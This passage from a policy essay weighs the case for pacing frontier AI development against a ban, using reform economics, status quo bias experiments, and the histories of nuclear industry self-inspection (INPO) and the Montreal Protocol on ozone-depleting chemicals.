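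Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the only federal bill it had supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) also criticizes the race to the top, because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" and rivals who copied them would still be unsafe. VandeHei and Allen reported that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to go further than their employers and stop training new models entirely.

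### Whether a modest agreement is worth having

Supporters of pacing reply that a modest agreement is much more likely to happen. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible, and he also believes that it would sacrifice great benefits and that developers can build AI safely without one. Only the claim about feasibility is likely to interest someone who already believes a ban would be better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestrained race carries a 20% risk of disaster. Pacing would cut the risk to 12% and has a 40% chance of adoption, while a ban would cut it to 2% and has a 5% chance. Campaigning for pacing then lowers the expected risk by 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 percentage points, and campaigning for a ban lowers it by 0.05 × 18 = 0.9. The ban would need about an 18% chance of adoption to be the better goal. But if pacing cut the risk only to 19%, campaigning for it would lower the expected risk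 by just 0.4 points, and the ban would be the better goal even with a 5% chance. Advocates of pacing and advocates of a ban can therefore agree that a ban is unlikely and still disagree about what to ask for.

The calculation treats the two goals as separate, but a modest agreement could affect the chances of a stronger one. It could make a stronger one easier to reach by putting evaluators inside companies and giving governments practice at checking compliance. It could also make a stronger one harder to reach by persuading the public that the problem had been dealt with. Westover and Sheffield fear a stamp of approval partly for this reason.

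A ban would also face the problem of measurement. AI models already outperform people at many tasks but not at others, so regulators would have to decide which abilities count towards matching human performance. A general pause could be easier to police, because inspectors could measure the size of a training run without having to judge how dangerous the finished model would be.

### Evidence about the gain and the cost

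A trial could test the predictions of both groups of critics. Leaders who wanted a cartel would use a slowdown to save money or raise prices, while leaders who wanted safety would move computing power and staff into safety research. Embedded evaluators could report which had happened without revealing any company's plans to its rivals. Published waiting times and compliance costs would show whether small developers were bearing an unfair share of the burden, although it could take years to see whether fewer new companies were reaching the frontier.

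Researchers could test Westover and Sheffield's objection by giving assessors models with planted faults. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous and assessors never reject a safe one. If they catch half of the dangerous models, about 5% of the models they approve will still be dangerous. If they catch nine in ten, the figure falls to about 1%. The worse the assessors do, the stronger the case for a pause over a checkpoint system. Planted faults might be easier to find than real ones, though, so assessors who do well on the test could still miss a real danger.

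The more the arrangement costs, the more it must reduce risk to be worth joining. A developer that expects it to cost 2% of the company's value, and that counts only its own losses, should join if that cuts its chance of losing everything by about two percentage points. If the risk from racing is 20%, the arrangement has to remove only a tenth of it, but if the risk is 1%, even an arrangement that eliminated it would not be worth the cost. Cheaper audits might therefore persuade a critic who objects mainly to the burden on small companies, but someone who thinks the danger is a hoax would need evidence that it is real.

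## Whether the lack of a precedent itself prevents a switch

A developer that fears being overtaken would have the same fear if the arrangement had a fifty-year record in another industry. The effect of lacking a record is easier to see in a developer with no rivals, which may still doubt that the arrangement works or simply prefer to carry on as before. Doubt alone is a weak reason to refuse something reversible. In the earlier example of a trial with an exit clause, a 29% chance of success was enough to make joining worthwhile. If people refuse reversible changes with better odds than that, there must be another explanation. Economists have studied uncertainty about who gains and loses as a possible explanation, and psychologists have studied attachment to the status quo.

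### A reform that voters would keep but never try

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) argue in *Resistance to Reform* that governments often reject policies that would raise a country's total income because the public may know how many people would gain but not which ones.

Rodrik (1996), in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, gives an example. A hundred people vote on a reform that will raise the incomes of 51 of them by 5 zlotys each and cut the incomes of the other 49 by 1 zloty each. The net gain is 255 − 49 = 206 zlotys, and everyone knows these figures. If each voter also knew which group they were in, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. But suppose that only 49 people know they will gain. The other 51 know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, but not which. Each of them expects (2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51, a loss of about 0.76 zlotys, and votes no. The reform fails by 51 to 49, although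 the voters are rational, do not mind risk and agree about its overall effects.

Ignorance can also help to pass a reform that most people will regret. In another example from Fernandez and Rodrik, 30% of people gain 0.3 each and 70% lose about 0.067 each, but 90% cannot tell which group they will be in. Each of that 90% expects a small gain, about 0.015, and votes yes. Once the reform is in force, the losers discover who they are and can repeal it at the next vote. But when voters reject a reform, they don't learn who would have gained, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. A reform that a majority would keep after trying it can therefore fail at every vote.

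In the hundred-voter example, holding a trial first would not help if a second majority vote decided whether to continue. The 51 unsure voters can foresee that the reform will benefit 51 of the hundred, who will outvote the 49 losers and make it permanent, so agreeing to the trial is no safer than agreeing to the reform. If each loser could leave individually, the unsure voters would accept a trial that lasted less than about a fifth of the whole period, because their likely losses would stop early while any gains continued. A nervous participant therefore needs to know who can end a trial as well as how long it lasts.

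Promises of compensation have the same weakness. Rodrik points out that the winners will have enough votes to keep the reform without paying the losers, so the losers have no reason to believe the promise. Money set aside in advance would work better. If the 49 sure winners each put 0.80 zlotys into a fund that paid the other 51 as soon as the reform passed, the unsure voters would expect to come out slightly ahead, and the sure winners would still gain 4.20 each.

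Fernandez and Rodrik also give a reason to be wary of small or short trials. In their main model, workers have to pay for training before they learn how well they would do in a growing industry, and a small reform does not make the training worthwhile. A temporary reform may not either. If a developer must spend 3 on a safety team at the start and then gains 2 a year from the arrangement, it is 1 ahead after two years but 1 behind after a one-year trial. The exit clause that reassures a doubtful developer can therefore discourage it from preparing properly, and the trial may then show most of the costs and few of the benefits. However, a larger reform frightens people who dislike risk.

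### What happened when governments went ahead

The theory predicts that some reforms will be unpopular before they start and popular afterwards. Fernandez and Rodrik find this pattern in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In each case an authoritarian government opened the country to trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the policy's strongest defenders. These reforms all succeeded, though, and reforms that a government imposed and then abandoned would be easier to overlook.

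Reforms can also last without staying popular. Public support for Poland's rapid market reforms of 1990 declined as unemployment rose, and former Communists returned to power in 1993. Rodrik judged that the reforms had by then become largely irreversible and that the new government did not dare to touch them.

In a democratic example, Stockholm tested a congestion charge for several months in 2006, then suspended it and held a referendum. Most residents had opposed the charge before the trial, but a majority of the city's voters chose to keep it. Drivers could see within days that the streets were emptier. A few months of slower AI development would give voters no comparable benefit to notice.

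### When ignorance makes agreement easier

In *Resistance to Reform* (1998), a reply to Fernandez and Rodrik, Ciccone argued that this kind of uncertainty can just as well help a reform. He considered a simpler case in which nobody knows whether they will win or lose. Everyone then votes on the average result, so uncertainty blocks only policies that would reduce total income. The hundred-voter example is biased against good reforms because some voters already know they will win, which leaves the rest with worse odds.

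Ciccone also noted that people adapt once a reform is in force. Suppose 40 people would gain 5 each and 60 would lose 1 each. The reform would fail if everyone knew which group they were in, but if nobody knew, each person would expect to gain 1.4 and vote for it. The 60 losers could repeal it at a second vote, but if 11 of them had meanwhile moved into work that the reform favoured, it would survive by 51 to 49. Similarly, a developer that had hired safety staff and won customers with its test results might defend rules it once opposed.

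This matters more for an agreement among companies than for a law, because a company can refuse to sign whatever the majority wants. Suppose three of five developers would gain 3 each from the arrangement and the other two would lose 1 each. If none knows which it will be, each expects to gain (3 × 3 − 2 × 1)/5 = 1.4, and all five sign. If a trial first reveals which two would lose, those two refuse, and an arrangement that needs all five fails. People who want to test every part before anyone commits seldom discuss this risk. It is smaller if the winners can compensate the losers, or if developers sign before the trial and accept a penalty for leaving.

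The hundred-voter problem is a better model of a legislature, where small companies may oppose a bill because they cannot tell how it would affect them. They may need information more than a trial. Rodrik's reform would pass if just the two winners among the 51 unsure voters knew beforehand that they would gain. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds let most companies see at once that the heaviest duties would not apply to them.

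Two other things weaken the bias in politics. Fernandez and Rodrik assume that people who feel more strongly do not easily gain more influence. Otherwise, sure winners with 5 zlotys at stake could out-lobby people who expect to lose 0.76. AI companies lobby heavily, so Congress is likely to hear from whoever has most at stake, on either side. Voters may also care about more than their own incomes. In a voting experiment, *Social Preferences and Voting on Reform* (Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub, 2014) found that many people who stood to lose from a reform voted for it because they valued the larger total payoff, which reduced the bias against reform.

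### Firms that wait for one another

Companies can also stay with an old system they would all like to leave. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled firms that share a technical standard and could move to a better one. The new standard's value to each firm depends on how many others adopt it. If the firms know that they all prefer the new standard, they all move, because the first can count on the rest to follow. If each firm knows only its own preference, the keenest firms move at once, but lukewarm firms wait for someone else to start, so two lukewarm firms may never move even though each would gladly have moved with the other.

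Suppose the developers in the first section's stag hunt can move one after the other, and each sees what the other does. If the first switches, the second gets 4 by following and 3 by racing, so it follows. The first developer can predict this, so it switches without needing any special trust. But suppose it suspects that its rival has different priorities and would race regardless. If it goes first, it gets 4 if the rival is willing to follow and 0 if not, while if it waits, it gets 2. It therefore goes first only if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to be willing. If two willing developers each put that chance at 40%, both will keep racing.

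Farrell and Saloner found that communication ends this kind of waiting when the firms' preferences agree, because neither firm has a reason to lie about whether it likes the new standard. When their preferences differ, communication can make inertia worse. Communication would probably also help developers adopt common safety standards, such as a shared format for incident reports. It would help much less with a speed limit, because a developer that intends to race gains from falsely promising to slow down. In the stag hunt, that developer gets 3 if its rival believes the promise and 2 if the rival does not. Friendly public statements are therefore good evidence that a shared standard is achievable, but weak evidence about a slowdown unless something makes the promise binding.

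### Groups that get stuck and groups that recover

Laboratory experiments on coordination suggest that a group's own history can act as a precedent that helps or hinders later coordination. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) paid people according to their own effort and the lowest effort in their group. Everyone earned most if all chose the highest level, but large groups soon fell to the lowest, while fixed pairs usually cooperated. Group size explains part of the difference. If each person is 90% likely to choose the highest level, both members of a pair will choose it 81% of the time, but all members of a group of fifteen will do so only 21% of the time. After one disappointing round, a cautious person has good reason to choose a lower level in the next.

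Groups that have failed to coordinate can later succeed. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006) let groups get stuck at low effort and then raised the reward for coordinating. Many groups recovered, and large increases worked no better than small ones. When the researchers later cut the reward, groups that had reached a higher level mostly stayed there. If developers behaved like this, a temporary subsidy or tax break could get an arrangement started, and its own record might then help to sustain it. However, the result is more relevant to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because the players had no reason to cheat once the others were cooperating.

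The results are less encouraging when a group does not know how much restraint it needs. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) asked people to contribute to a common fund to avert a shared loss. Groups usually succeeded when they knew exactly how much the fund required, but contributed too little when they knew only a range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. This counts against the view that shared danger makes restraint self-enforcing. Developers could not learn where Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold lies from other industries' agreements, so research on how to measure the danger might help more than a precedent would.

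Some reformers hope to reach a demanding arrangement through milder ones, and one study of AI agents gives this idea limited support. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of AI agents that had settled on a shared word, and measured how large a committed minority it took to move each population to a different one. Going through an intermediate word sometimes required less commitment in total than a direct change, and occasionally allowed a change that was otherwise impossible. But fewer than 10% of the routes with one intermediate step reduced the total commitment needed, and Flint and colleagues warn that an intermediate convention can itself become entrenched. The agents ran on fairly small open models and earned the same reward whichever word they shared, so the finding is weak evidence about companies that would lose money by slowing down. At most,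 it suggests that planners should choose a first step that makes later ones easier, which an easy step such as incident reporting may not do.

### Attachment to the status quo

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested whether people favour an option merely because it is the current one. They gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. Some saw a neutral list of choices, while others saw the same list with one choice described as the existing policy or investment. The students were not paid to take part.

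These are some of the results from the questions with four options:

| Option | Chosen when it was the status quo | Chosen from a neutral list | Chosen when another option was the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 70–30 budget split | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| A bid of $115,000 | 76% | 58% | 45% |
| A job in the Midwest | 15% | 7% | 9% |

Seventeen of the 24 options followed the usual order, but the job in the Midwest did not. Across all the questions, an option's share was about 0.83 times its neutral share when it was an alternative to the status quo, and 17 percentage points higher than that when it was the status quo. If 60% of decision-makers would choose the arrangement from a neutral list, this formula predicts that about 50% would choose it when racing is the status quo.

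The status quo's advantage matters more when there are more alternatives. If two options were equally popular, the status quo would get 59% of the vote and the alternative 41%. With four equally popular options, the status quo would get 38.5% and each of the others 20.5%. The first section listed several possible arrangements, from common standards to a full pause. If supporters divide their efforts among all of them, racing may be more likely to continue by default. A single proposal would probably do better.

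Transition costs cannot explain these results. In one question, a landlord offered to pay all the costs of moving a firm's office. Students who imagined themselves in the newer of two buildings wanted an average rent cut of 22.4% to move to the older one. Students who started in the older building were willing to pay much less for the newer one, equivalent to 10.1% on the same scale. In another question, students leased aircraft for an airline for two years in a row and could change the fleet between years at no cost. When the forecast was bad, 43% of students making their first decision chose the large fleet, compared with 57% of those who had already chosen a fleet under a good forecast. Only about 25 students answered each version, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

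The basic effect has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans each, having published their plans in advance. They found strong evidence of the bias in the questions about budgets, investments and jobs, but not in the one about the colour of a car. They also describe a case with real money, in which two American states offered drivers similar choices with opposite defaults. In Pennsylvania, where drivers had a full right to sue after an accident unless they gave it up for cheaper insurance, 75% kept it. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay extra for the full right, only 20% bought it.

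### Whether racing is any better known

These experiments show that people favour the status quo, but the alternatives were not clearly less tested. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) came closer to isolating the effect of an alternative being less tested. The researchers offered 143 students at New York University gambles that depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. Some bags held 50 chips of each colour. The mix in the others was unknown until the end, when the researchers set it using digits from a stock market index. Students first chose between pairs of gambles while owning neither. Later, the researchers gave them one of the gambles, which paid $10 or $4, and asked whether they would swap it for each of the same alternatives.

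| Gamble the student owned | Alternative | Effect of ownership on the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | Known odds | +4 percentage points, could be chance |
| Known odds | Unknown odds | +12 points |
| Unknown odds | Known odds | +10 points |
| Unknown odds | Unknown odds | +1 point, could be chance |

The students preferred to keep what they had only when they knew the odds of one gamble and not of the other. The objection that nobody has tried the arrangement also applies to racing to superintelligence. Companies have experience competing over products, but they have no record of what happens when AI systems do most of the research on their successors. Someone who saw both paths as equally unknown would resemble the students in the last row, who showed almost no bias. Supporters of the arrangement might therefore achieve more by pointing out how little anyone knows about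 the race than by insisting that their own plan is safe.

The third row shows that a successful trial would not necessarily remove the bias. Students who owned a gamble with unknown odds were also reluctant to exchange it for one with known odds. A trial would still help, because many people prefer known odds when they own neither gamble. The researchers had to offer better prizes in the gambles with unknown odds to offset this preference.

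The bias was also small in money terms, since an alternative had to be worth only about 5% or 6% more to overcome it. In the original stag hunt, a 6% premium means that a developer switches only if 4*p* is at least 1.06 × (2 + *p*), where *p* is the chance that its rival switches. This raises the threshold for *p* from 67% to 72%. By comparison, a transition cost of 0.5 raised it to 83%, and a one-in-four chance that the arrangement would fail raised it to 89%. If the bias is about as small in executives as in the students, attachment to the status quo is a minor obstacle compared with practical costs and doubts about whether the arrangement would work.

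### Whether a crisis could replace a precedent

Many people expect governments to act on AI only after a serious accident. Rodrik thinks the similar idea in economics, that crises bring about reform, explains less than it seems to. Governments naturally reconsider policies that are failing, and if a country in crisis has not reformed, believers can always reply that the crisis is not yet severe enough. A prediction that a bad enough AI accident would lead to a switch has the same flaw, unless the person making it specifies in advance how bad the accident would have to be.

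Rodrik does suggest one way a crisis could help. He compares how much income a reform moves between groups with how much it adds overall. Under reasonable assumptions, abolishing a typical tariff shifts about five pesos between groups for every peso of net gain, so it creates many enemies for a small benefit. If a government combines abolition with a programme that ends runaway inflation and raises everyone's income by 10%, the ratio falls below one. Likewise, if people believed that a slowdown would spare everyone a disaster, they might accept the losses it imposed on particular companies. People who doubted the danger would see mainly a transfer from fast developers to slow ones.

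Groups may put off a change even when they all agree it is needed. Rodrik describes a model by Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen in which two groups suffer from inflation and the first to give in pays more of the cost of ending it. Neither knows how badly the other is suffering, so each waits for the other to give in. The United States and China could delay in the same way if each expected to get worse terms by proposing a slowdown first.

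### How far students, voters and simulated agents resemble companies

The bias may be weaker in an executive deciding whether to slow down a company than in a student answering a questionnaire, because the executive has more money at stake and a staff to analyse the options. Experience may also reduce it. Maltz and Romagnoli cite research by the economist John List showing that professional traders are less prone to the bias. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue that their questionnaire probably understates the bias in real life, because their students had no past decisions to defend and no colleagues pressing them to leave things alone, and the questions always pointed out that an alternative existed. Their argument seems stronger here, since the heads of AI companies have defended rapid development in public for years and raised enormous sums to pay for it.

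Voters are a reasonable proxy for legislators, who have to win majorities, but a weaker one for states. China and the United States cannot outvote each other, and neither can sue the other for breaking a promise. The simulated agents are the least comparable, since they had no investors or safety concerns and remembered only their last three interactions.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period shows that novelty does not stop every company from trying a small, reversible measure. Novelty may still be an obstacle to larger commitments.

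On balance, these results support the view that no rival will move first more than the view that novelty is itself a barrier. The clearest failures in the coordination experiments came from people's doubts about one another, and the one experiment that separated known from unknown odds found only a modest effect. The results also give some support to testing the parts first, because a trial can show who wins and who loses and give a group a good history to build on. But a trial that is too short or too mild, or that traps the losers, could leave people less willing to commit than before.

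### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could measure the effect of novelty more directly by taking rivalry out of the decision. Participants would play the stag hunt against a computer they knew would always cooperate. Half would see records of earlier groups that had tried the cooperative option, and half would get the same information about its odds with no record. If the second group refused the cooperative option more often, the lack of a precedent would be the cause, since neither group had a rival to fear. Repeating the experiment with human opponents would show how much rivalry adds. The researchers would need about 270 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 12 percentage points. There are far too few frontier developers for this test, but managers, investors and officials could take part as individuals.

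Companies' responses to a real offer would help show whether the lack of a precedent was stopping them. Suppose a government offered all the leading developers a conditional commitment, with evaluators to catch cheating quickly and a right to leave after three months. A company that refused could not easily cite the fear of being overtaken. If it accepted the same offer after another industry had tried something similar, novelty would be the likely reason for its first refusal. If it still refused, it probably doubted the danger or expected to win the race.

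## Nuclear power, ozone and gene splicing: untried arrangements that were adopted

Rivals have sometimes accepted a demanding safety arrangement that nobody had tried before. American nuclear utilities began inspecting one another after the country's worst reactor accident. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of profitable chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and in 1974 molecular biologists stopped some of their own gene-splicing experiments. Each group had reasons to fear going first, and in each case something reduced that fear.

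### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated wanted stricter government rules, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects every American nuclear power station.

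The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already checked whether nuclear plants obeyed the law. The companies took the new step of giving a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the authority to judge their operation of the plants against standards higher than the law's, although their own chief executives sat on its board. In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO calls this step unusual.

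The utilities stood to lose privacy and control. Engineers from other companies would see their worst problems, and a critical report could reach a newspaper or a lawyer suing the company. But the utilities had little reason to fear losing customers, because most American utilities had a regional monopoly in 1979. A company that spent more on training than its neighbour did not lose business to it. A utility therefore stood to lose far less by moving first than an AI developer would.

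They also had a lot to lose from one another's mistakes. After the accident, the NRC had other utilities shut down reactors of the same design until they modified them, and a second meltdown anywhere might have closed the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament. He calls the system that grew out of it communitarian regulation, meaning shared standards of conduct backed by pressure from other members.

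The commentator Jack Devanney gives liability law more of the credit. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator has to help pay for a large accident at anyone else's reactor, which in his view made the companies insure one another. But in 1979 an operator owed at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, much less than a long shutdown would have cost, so fear of losing permission to operate was probably the stronger motive.

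### How the inspections work

The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) explains that INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were engineers and managers borrowed for that one inspection, never from the company under review. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where it watched operators handle simulated emergencies. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to focus on ticking boxes.

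Between visits, INPO monitors data from the plants. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes a digital platform that lets a station compare its own reactors with one another and a head office compare its plants with the rest of the industry.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010 about 40% of sites had a 1 and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 means that the plant should shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The public never sees the grades. At a conference every autumn, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said that this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on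 the poor performer".

Secrecy makes the criticism franker. Plant workers talk more openly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear, and INPO forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage. But secrecy also prevents people living near a badly run plant from finding out its grade.

INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors then operating. INPO used part of the money to match industry salaries, which government inspectorates often cannot do.

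### Why members cannot easily leave

INPO membership is voluntary in name. Utilities insure their plants against damage and long shutdowns through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own. It charges less for sites with good grades, and a utility that left INPO would have to prove it had equally good oversight elsewhere. No utility had tried this by the time of the oil spill commission's report. At that time, the insurer could see the grades only at INPO's office, but INPO now gives it copies of the inspection reports, according to the NRC's report.

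Insurers had good reason to want the information. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a 1981 study that used nuclear premiums to calculate how often insurers expected a serious accident. The premiums implied about one accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government estimate was one in every 20,000. A country with 70 reactors would therefore expect an accident about every six years by the insurers' estimate, or every 290 years by the government's. A later review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

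Plant owners also had reason to take INPO seriously because the regulator, the NRC, could act on its concerns. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, with little effect. Its concerns then prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting, a panel convened by INPO condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO was then a little over eight years old, and the oil spill commission regarded the episode as the moment the industry learned how much power INPO had.

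INPO tells a utility to report any breach of federal rules to the NRC, and makes sure the NRC is informed if the utility does not report it. INPO does not replace public inspection. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations instead of carrying out its own, but it did find that the NRC had sometimes not issued a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

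### How much safer INPO made the plants

The plants have run better. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% three decades later. The oil spill commission also reported that emergency shutdowns had become much rarer and that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level. At the end of 2024, radiation doses and industrial accidents were close to record lows, although emergency shutdowns had risen for a few months after two exceptionally good years.

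INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine because every operator joined, leaving no American plants for comparison. The NRC also rewrote many of its rules after Three Mile Island, and electricity markets changed. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked deregulation and mergers in the industry to a 10% improvement in reactors' operating performance, mostly through fewer and shorter outages. Time in operation is also a better measure of reliability than of safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage.

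Peach Bottom is better evidence than the trends, because the steps from INPO's complaints to the managers' departure are documented. But their departure took three years and a government order. Without the NRC or the insurer, INPO might have kept sending letters without getting the managers removed.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The utilities could clean up their industry without losing sales to one another, but makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could not count on that. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity, promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile campaigned against regulation.

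The United States moved first, phasing out most CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, but European governments rejected its approach. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that American companies lost 20% of the world market as a result. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped to organise an industry lobby against them. DuPont also stopped funding its research on substitutes, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained legal.

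British scientists announced in 1985 that a hole had opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody yet knew whether CFCs had caused it. The following summer, DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would eventually do serious damage, and the company expected strict American rules unless it acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international protocol to limit emissions, arguing that only cooperation among countries would be effective. It added that industry could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years if it had the necessary incentives.

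A global limit suited DuPont because it would bind European rivals too and was likely to be milder than a purely American law. It would also create a market for substitutes, which the company expected to sell with fewer competitors and for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. Those CFCs had been barely profitable for years. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont followed its economic interests, and that the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home encouraged this. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues more generally that companies' technology choices shaped the rules as well as being shaped by them.

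DuPont supported a treaty before it was willing to give up CFCs. *Du Pont*, a hostile history by Greenpeace, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused to halt production, but three weeks later the company announced a complete phase-out. An international panel had just reported that ozone was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas, the head of the company's CFC business, gave the end of the century as the deadline and urged governments to ratify the treaty faster.

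Heckert attributed the decision to the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect decided in 1986, when it began moving towards substitutes, and that the new findings only brought the date forward. Either way, DuPont accepted international limits before it had a finished substitute for CFCs or proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole.

### What the treaty required

The governments negotiating in Montreal could build on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which they had signed in March 1985. The convention set no limits on any chemical. It committed them to protect the ozone layer in general terms and to share research, and it set up regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols later. They could therefore negotiate over CFCs without also having to create an institution to manage the resulting agreement.

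The protocol, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze each country's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from July 1989. It required consumption to be 20% below that level from July 1993 and 50% below it from July 1998. Poorer countries with low consumption could wait ten years longer.

The limits applied to both production and consumption, which was defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so anything it sold them counted against its own allowance. Members also had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to ban imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators.

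The protocol would take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption. Until then, countries that had ratified it had no obligations under it, so ratifying was a conditional commitment of the kind described earlier. The United States ratified in April 1988, Japan in September, the Soviet Union in November and Britain on 16 December, two weeks before the protocol took effect.

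Countries reported their own production and trade every year. They put off deciding how to deal with cheats until their first meeting, but they did make it hard to leave. A member could give notice only after four years under the limits, and then had to wait another year.

### How joining came to pay

The ozone layer protects every country, including those that do nothing to preserve it, so each country has a reason to let others make the cuts. In a simplified version with invented numbers, ten countries choose whether to stop making a harmful chemical. Each country that stops gives up 3 units of benefit and provides 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself. Stopping therefore leaves a country 2 units worse off, whatever the others do, even though each would be 7 units better off if all ten stopped than if none did.

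Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, which costs an outsider 0.4 for each member.

| Other countries that have joined | Joining | Staying out, free trade | Staying out, trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 5.4 |

Under free trade, a country always does better by staying out of the treaty, but with trade limits it does better by joining once six others have joined. This turns the free-rider problem into a stag hunt. No country wants to be among the first few to join, but early ratifiers risk nothing if the treaty binds nobody until seven countries have ratified. Once it takes effect, the remaining three do better by joining.

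Substitutes make the start even easier. If they halve the cost of stopping to 1.5, a country gains by joining once two others have joined. Payments can also lower the cost for a poor country. In London in 1990, rich countries set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs, and by 2007 they had put $2.27 billion into it.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits the trade limits above all. He notes that members never had to impose them because the threat was enough. The threat was believable because a ban would also have stopped CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty, which gave members their own reasons to carry it out. Consistent with the table, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, caution that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a game in which countries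 still have to coordinate. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, similarly regards participation thresholds as a way to coordinate rather than a reason to join.

The richest countries faced less difficulty than the numbers suggest. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country took part. Acting alone was worthwhile for the country as a whole but would have hurt American companies, and the treaty removed much of their reason to object.

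The climate treaty signed in Kyoto ten years later shows how much the incentives mattered. The Kyoto Protocol also had a threshold for taking effect, but no trade limits. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could demand an easier target for that period. Canada ratified the treaty, and in 2005 its emissions were about 30 percentage points over its limit. A promise that takes effect only if others join protects whoever makes it, but doesn't give others a reason to join. In 1992, for example, the European Community offered to tax carbon if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the idea.

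### Tightening the limits

The original Montreal Protocol was too weak. By DuPont's own analysis in the Los Angeles Times, ozone destruction would still have more than doubled over the following century. But the protocol required scientists to review its limits by 1990 and at least every four years after that. A two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of all members' consumption of the listed chemicals could then tighten the limits on them for every member, including those that had voted no.

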